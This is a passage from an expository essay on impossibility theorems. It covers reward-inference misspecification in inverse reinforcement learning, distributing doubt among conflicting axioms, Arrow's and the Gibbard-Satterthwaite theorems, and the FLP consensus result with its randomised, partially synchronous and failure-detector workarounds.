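| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if she sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Only a wrong value of $\beta$ |
| Maximum causal entropy (she maximises reward plus a bonus for unpredictability) | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on the bonus |

Suppose the woman likes tea best, then coffee, then water. She picks tea 50% of the time, water 30% and coffee 20%, because she finds the coffee machine confusing. If we assume Boltzmann rationality, we correctly infer that tea is her favourite but wrongly conclude that she prefers water to coffee.

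Other small errors can do much more damage, such as an error in the discount factor, the number by which we multiply a reward for each timestep of delay. Suppose the woman's discount factor is 0.9 but we assume it is 0.91. The reward function we infer could include a bonus of 91 for entering a café and a penalty of 100 for leaving it one timestep later. With a discount factor of 0.91, the penalty is worth 91 when she enters and cancels the bonus, so we can't tell from her behaviour whether they belong in her reward function. With her real discount factor, the penalty is worth 90, so the visit appears to gain her 1. If we make both numbers a thousand times larger, it appears to gain her 1,000.

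We can't avoid this by using 0.91 throughout, because her real reward function may contain bonuses and penalties that cancel only at 0.9. Skalse and Abate measure the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies the same way, to 1. They prove that if the discount factor is wrong, however slightly, we can't guarantee a difference below 0.5. The same is true if we are wrong about how actions affect the world. These results apply to all three standard models and probably to most others.

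Small errors in measuring behaviour can also matter. Someone who picks tea 50.1% of the time and someone who picks it 49.9% of the time behave almost identically but have opposite preferences. Skalse and Abate rely on these nearly indifferent people in their proof, and suggest that we might reasonably exclude such cases.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) contains an earlier version of these conditions. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) concludes that a very slightly wrong model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function. These theorems concern the worst case, so they don't show how often such errors happen. In experiments in 2021, Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan found that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors, but that improving the model reduces them.

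### Learning biases or limiting them

We could try to learn the planner instead of assuming it, as Rohin Shah and colleagues did in 2019. One of their approaches began with a noisily rational planner and adjusted it to fit the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent. Another learned the planner from tasks for which the researchers already knew the reward. Each approach adds an assumption that Theorem 1 lacks. The first assumes that people are close to rational, and the second assumes that we already know what they want in some situations. Shah and colleagues concluded that learning biases this way faces significant practical difficulties.

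Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume only a limit on how much a person's mistakes cost. Suppose the rewards for tea and coffee are positive or zero and add up to 1, and let $x$ be the reward for tea. If a woman always picks tea and loses at most $\varepsilon$ by doing so, then

$$x \geq \frac{1 - \varepsilon}{2}.$$

When $\varepsilon$ is 0, she is perfectly rational and tea must be at least as good as coffee. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, $x$ could be as low as 0.4, so coffee might be slightly better. When $\varepsilon$ is 1, we learn nothing. By varying $\varepsilon$, we can move gradually from full rationality to no assumption.

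We can combine evidence from several people if they share the same reward function. If somebody else always picks coffee and loses at most 0.5, then $x$ is at most 0.75. Kim and colleagues prove that combining such limits can recover the reward functions that make the best policy optimal if people's behaviour is varied enough, even when nobody behaves close to optimally. They also construct cases in which their method makes very small errors while methods that assume noisy rationality keep making large ones. Those methods tend to assign high rewards to whatever people do often, including their common mistakes.

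This method works only if the limits are correct. If the woman really loses 0.6 by choosing tea and we assume that she loses at most 0.2, we will rule out her true values. We can't check the limit against her behaviour without already knowing what she wants, so it is another normative assumption. The method also never rules out the possibility that all options are equally good, which fits any behaviour. Kim and colleagues therefore need a further rule for choosing among the remaining reward functions.

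We can also settle for learning less. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers a learner that interacts with another agent and can change that agent's environment. The learner tries to recover only the part of the agent's reward that matters strategically, because the full reward is generally impossible to recover even with unlimited data. Changing the environment helps because the paper assumes the agent is noisily rational. If the agent could have any planner, new environments would only reveal more of its policy, and Theorem 1 would still apply.

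How accurate the rationality assumption needs to be also depends on how we use the inferred values. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) points out that economics and inverse reinforcement learning both assume that people maximise expected reward given their beliefs, and that in both fields several reward functions can explain the same behaviour. It describes a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate which routes people prefer, and then improved the quality of its recommendations by 16% to 24%. Drivers don't have to be perfectly rational for this to work, because a route is useful if it resembles the ones they already choose. An AI meant to correct people's mistakes can't rely on resemblance, because it has to know which of their choices were mistakes.

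## Choosing between candidate axioms and checking the choice

When several axioms have proved necessary, we still have to decide which one to give up. We can start with how confident we can be in each. Suppose you have a credence, or degree of confidence from 0 to 1, in each of $n$ axioms that can't all be true. However things turn out, at most $n - 1$ of them are true, so the number you expect to be true can't be more than that. This expected number is the sum of your credences:

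$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Pr(A_i) \leq n - 1.$$

Four such axioms can therefore have an average credence of at most 0.75. Someone who gives each of them 0.9 has a total of 3.6 and must lower it by at least 0.6. They could lower all four to 0.75, or keep three at 0.9 and lower the fourth to 0.3. The theorem sets a minimum for the total doubt, but we need evidence from outside it to decide how to distribute that doubt.

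Suppose that before you noticed the conflict, you gave three axioms 0.95 and the fourth 0.7, and treated them as independent. You then thought there was about a 40% chance that at least one was false. Now that you know this for certain, you should divide each doubt by 0.4. Your doubt about the fourth axiom rises from 0.3 to 0.75, and your doubt about each of the others rises from 0.05 to 0.125. You doubted the fourth axiom six times as much as each of the others before, and you still do. (The doubts now add up to more than 1 because more than one axiom may be false.)

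We have to read a credence in a condition on voting rules as confidence that any acceptable rule must satisfy it, because the condition itself isn't true or false in the ordinary sense. This reading adds the premise that some rule is acceptable. Someone who thinks every voting rule is unacceptable can be certain of all five of Arrow's conditions.

Equal blame shares don't reflect outside evidence. The best evidence against an axiom is a case where it gives an answer we can see is wrong without knowing the theorem, as with the houses in Kleinberg's clustering problem. Finding that the reasons people give for an axiom support only something weaker also weakens the case for it. An attractive escape example is evidence against a requirement, because it shows that it's acceptable to give it up, but not against a factual premise. For example, a protocol that would work well on a network with no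 delays doesn't show that our network has none.

### The replacement test

Giving up an axiom may only lead to another impossibility. To check, we drop the axiom, add whatever weaker condition we would still want in its place, and look for a new conflict. We should also try adding other conditions that seem as hard to give up as the original ones. Thornley did this in population ethics, and the impossibility returned once small risks replaced small losses.

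For Arrow's independence condition (IIA), the most serious challenge comes from the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, discussed earlier with the computer searches. The theorem covers rules that pick a single winner from three or more options, allow any strict rankings, and let every option win for some profile. Such a rule can be strategy-proof, meaning that no voter ever gains by submitting a false ranking, only if it is a dictatorship.

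*Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) proves that strategic voting is possible in every significant voting system that doesn't use chance. The proof relies on a more general result about game forms, which specify the moves and outcomes of a game but not how much the players value the outcomes.

The theorem doesn't involve IIA or a social ranking. Giving up IIA lets us use the Borda count, but voters can still gain with it by misreporting their rankings. One might conclude that IIA was not the real problem.

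That would be premature, because strategy-proofness restricts rules in much the same way. It implies monotonicity, the condition that if A wins and voters then change their rankings without moving A below anything it was above, A must still win. Suppose one voter made such a change and the winner became B. Under a strategy-proof rule, the voter must have preferred A to B in the old ranking, or they could have gained by reporting the new one. They must also prefer B to A in the new ranking, or they could gain by reporting the old one. But then A has fallen below B, which contradicts our assumption about the change.

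Reny (2001), in *Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem*, prints proofs of the two theorems in parallel columns. Both adapt Geanakoplos's method of finding a dictator by raising one option in the voters' rankings, one voter at a time. The proofs go through the same profiles, and monotonicity has the same role in the Gibbard-Satterthwaite proof as IIA has in the proof of Arrow's theorem.

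*Social aggregators* (Eliaz, 2004) identifies a condition that the two theorems share, called Preference Reversal. It requires that if society switches from A to B, at least one voter must have switched from preferring A to preferring B. Pareto and IIA together imply this when society produces a full ranking. Monotonicity implies it when society picks a winner. To see why, suppose the winner changes from A to B although no voter has made that switch. Now move A and B to the top of every ballot in the second election, without changing their order. B must still win, because nobody has lowered it. But A must win too, because nobody has lowered A since the first election.

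Eliaz proves that with at least three options, any rule satisfying Pareto and Preference Reversal is a dictatorship if social preferences meet two mild conditions. Barberà (2003), in *A Theorem on Preference Aggregation*, also derives both results from a single theorem, which yields Wilson's theorem and Sen's theorem on the conflict between Pareto and individual liberty as well.

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem assumes a condition closely related to IIA, so it is not independent evidence that IIA isn't responsible for Arrow's impossibility result. The Borda count avoids Arrow's result by violating the condition the two theorems share.

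The theorem does undermine the stronger claim that everything would be fine without IIA. It also gives us a reason to reconsider unrestricted domain, which both theorems assume. If an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences, we can choose the median of their favourite points. A voter whose favourite is to the left of the median can move the median only by claiming a favourite to the right of it, which makes the result worse for them. Restricting the domain to such preferences avoids both theorems, whereas relaxing IIA avoids only Arrow's. So unrestricted domain is the better condition to give up if we need protection from strategic voting and the voters have single-peaked preferences. Otherwise, the case for relaxing IIA stands, but we have to accept some strategic voting.

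We could also draw one ballot at random and elect its first choice, so that nobody has a reason to lie. But a candidate whom one voter in a thousand supports would then have a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning.

### An impossibility about agreement between computers

The most convincing way to defend a relaxation is to prove that it is the smallest one that avoids the impossibility. Computer scientists have proved such a result for the consensus problem, in which several computers must agree on a value. For example, the computers that store a bank's records must all record a transaction or all discard it.

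In 1985, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that no protocol can meet all of these conditions:

- Asynchrony: there is no limit on how long a message takes or how slowly a computer runs, and the computers have no synchronised clocks and no way to detect a crash.
- Determinism: a computer's state and the message it receives settle what it does next.
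- Fault tolerance: the protocol must work even if one computer stops without warning.
- Agreement: no two computers decide differently.
- Non-triviality: each of the values 0 and 1 is a possible decision.
- Termination: some computer always decides eventually.

They assume that messages arrive correctly and exactly once, so unreliable communication isn't to blame.

The proof calls a situation bivalent if either decision is still possible. It first shows that some starting situation is bivalent. Suppose three computers always decide 0 with inputs 000 and always decide 1 with inputs 111. If no starting situation is bivalent, the decision must change somewhere along the chain 000, 001, 011, 111. Say it changes between 001 and 011, where only the middle computer's input differs. If that computer crashes immediately, the other two have the same information in both situations, so they make the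 same decision in both. This contradicts the assumption that the decision changes there.

Next, the proof shows that we can always deliver the oldest waiting message and still end up in a bivalent situation, if necessary by letting other steps happen first. If we couldn't, then at some point delivering the message to a computer $p$ immediately would lead to one decision, and delivering it after one more step would lead to the other.

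- If a different computer takes that extra step, the order of the two steps makes no difference, so they can't lead to different decisions.
- If $p$ takes it, the others must be able to decide without hearing from $p$, which may have crashed. But $p$ may only be slow. Its delayed steps could then lead to either decision, although the others have already made one.

Repeating this produces a run in which every message arrives and no computer crashes, yet none ever decides. The possibility of a crash is enough to cause this, because the others can't safely wait for a computer that is slow to reply.

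### What each way out changes

Fischer and colleagues called for more realistic assumptions about timing and less strict requirements on the solution, rather than concluding that consensus is impossible in practice. Four ways to avoid their impossibility result change different premises.

| Way out | What changes | What we lose |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes only before the start | Fault tolerance | Protection against a crash partway through |
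| Random choices | Determinism and termination | Any fixed limit on how long a decision takes |
| Partial synchrony | Asynchrony | Any guarantee of progress while messages are late |
| Failure detector | The lack of information about crashes | The ability to run on a purely asynchronous system |

All four protocols need more than half of the computers to keep working.

Fischer and colleagues also describe the protocol for the first row. Each computer broadcasts a message and waits for messages from enough others to make up a majority. The computers then share lists of whose messages they received, which lets them all identify the same core group and apply the same rule to its inputs. The protocol works even though nobody knows in advance which computers are dead, so the impossibility depends on computers dying during the run, not on uncertainty about which ones are dead at the start.

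*Another Advantage of Free Choice* (Ben-Or, 1983) added coin tosses. Let $N$ be the number of computers and $t$ the largest number that may crash, with $N > 2t$. In each round, every computer does the following.

1. It sends its current value to everyone and waits for $N - t$ values. If more than $N/2$ of them are the same, it proposes that value to everyone. Otherwise it sends a blank proposal.
2. It waits for $N - t$ proposals. If any of them contains a value, it adopts that value, and if more than $t$ do, it also decides on it. If they are all blank, it tosses a coin to choose its next value.

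Two computers can't propose different values in the same round, because any two majorities share a member. If one computer decides, more than $t$ computers proposed its value, so every other computer receives at least one of those proposals and adopts the value. They all decide on it in the next round. If no computer decides, the coin tosses will eventually match.

This can take a long time. If every computer tosses a coin, the chance that they all match is one in four for three computers, but about one in a million for 21. Ben-Or notes that the expected number of rounds may grow exponentially, though it stays constant if the number of faulty computers grows no faster than the square root of $N$.

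The impossibility depends on the termination requirement as well as on determinism. Aguilera and Toueg (2012) point out in *The correctness proof of Ben-Or’s randomized consensus algorithm* that randomised protocols also weaken termination, so that the computers decide with probability 1 instead of in every possible run. Neither change alone is enough to avoid the impossibility. If a randomised protocol terminated whatever the coins showed, we could replace the coins with a fixed list of results and get a deterministic protocol of the kind that Fischer and colleagues ruled out. If we weakened termination but kept the computers deterministic, an adversary controlling the delays could still bring about the endless run with certainty.

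Aguilera and Toueg also found that Ben-Or's protocol can fail if the computers share a single coin instead of tossing separate ones, even though everyone who tosses a shared coin gets the same result. If at least a third of the computers may crash, an adversary that can see the results and control the delays has at least a 50% chance of preventing a decision forever. The protocol therefore depends on the coins being separate as well as random.

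Partial synchrony relaxes the timing premise. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer consider two versions in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*. In one, message delays have a limit that nobody knows. In the other, the computers know the limit, but it holds only from some unknown time onwards. Their protocols never allow disagreement, even if messages are late, and reach a decision once the limit has held for long enough.

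We could also describe the second version as a weakening of termination that keeps full asynchrony but requires a decision only in runs where the limit eventually holds. Dwork and colleagues show that the two descriptions are equivalent. Any disagreement would occur at a definite moment, and the limit could start to hold after that, so a protocol that is safe whenever the limit eventually holds is always safe. Whether we attribute the impossibility to asynchrony or to termination therefore depends on how we describe the change.

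Under partial synchrony, the computers can tolerate fewer crashes. A protocol needs $2t + 1$ computers to tolerate $t$ crashes, so five computers can tolerate only two, whereas with known limits on delays and on computers' relative speeds, a protocol can tolerate any number of crashes.

Asynchrony combines several premises, and *On the Minimal Synchronism Needed for Distributed Consensus*, by Dolev, Dwork and Stockmeyer, examines them separately. According to Dwork and colleagues, the impossibility holds if either message delays or computers' relative speeds have no limit, so restoring only one of these limits doesn't help.

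### The least information that is enough

A failure detector gives each computer hints about which others have crashed. The hints can be wrong. Chandra, Hadzilacos and Toueg, in *The Weakest Failure Detector for Solving Consensus*, study a detector that has only to meet two conditions:

- After some time, at least one working computer permanently suspects each crashed computer.
- After some time, there is a working computer that no working computer suspects.

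The detector can make infinitely many mistakes, and the computers never have to know when its hints have become reliable. Chandra and Toueg had already shown that this detector is enough for consensus if a majority of the computers keep working. The 1996 paper proves that any detector that makes consensus possible provides at least as much information, because the computers can use its output to build this detector.

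The proof has to work for every possible detector, including one that gives its hints in an unknown code. The consensus protocol that works with that detector must be able to use the hints, so Chandra and colleagues extract the information through the protocol. *Simple CHT* (2013) is a later proof for computers that share memory. It relies on the impossibility of consensus to show that a detector that eventually names the same working computer to everyone provides the least information that suffices.

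Comparing the detectors' descriptions isn't enough. Chandra and colleagues consider a detector under which all working computers must eventually suspect every crashed one, but only a majority must stop suspecting some particular working computer. The first condition is more demanding than the original detector's and the second is less demanding, so neither detector looks weaker. But when a majority of the computers keep working, they can convert the new detector's output into the original's.

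This result is much stronger than an escape example, but it compares only failure detectors. Ben-Or's protocol needs no information about crashes, so the theorem doesn't show that everyone has to relax that premise. If half or more of the computers may crash, consensus requires a strictly stronger detector. A purely asynchronous system can't provide even the weakest one, because it could then solve consensus without help. Engineers have to get information about crashes from elsewhere, such as from assumptions about timing.

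The case for relaxing IIA is less complete. Gendler's theorem identifies the rules that satisfy modified IIA and some other conditions, but it doesn't show that every acceptable weakening of IIA must give up as much.

### Judging someone else's claim

Suppose someone claims to have found the axiom responsible for an impossibility. These checks will catch the most common mistakes.

1. Ask for an example that satisfies every other axiom, and check it against the original wording of each one. If they have relaxed two premises and credited one, the example will violate an axiom they haven't mentioned. Anyone who says that coin tosses alone solve consensus will fail this check, because Ben-Or's protocol doesn't terminate in every run.

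2. Ask whether their argument would work equally well against another axiom. If all they have shown is that the contradiction disappears without the axiom, it would, because that is true of every axiom in a minimal inconsistent set.

3. Ask what they have against the axiom apart from the theorem. Someone who blames the least familiar axiom will usually say that it looks technical or isn't obvious, but won't have a case where it gives the wrong answer. Suppose they start with a credence of 0.95 in each of three familiar axioms and 0.5 in a fourth that they have never thought about. If they treat the axioms as independent, the theorem will raise their doubt about the fourth to about 0.88, although they have learned nothing about it in particular.

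4. Rewrite the list with some axioms split or merged. If the verdict changes although the content hasn't, it depended on how they counted, as equal blame shares do when we split Arrow's social ordering condition in two.

5. Ask whether the axiom is a requirement or a factual premise. A bank can decide to accept slower transactions, but it can't decide that its computers never crash. If someone rejects a factual premise only because the alternative is convenient, they haven't given any evidence that it is false.

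6. Ask what they would put in the axiom's place, and apply the replacement test. If a similar impossibility returns, look for a condition that the two theorems share before blaming the axioms that remain.

7. If they say that their relaxation is the smallest possible, ask which alternatives they compared it with. A proof about failure detectors can't tell a bank whether it would do better with coin tosses.
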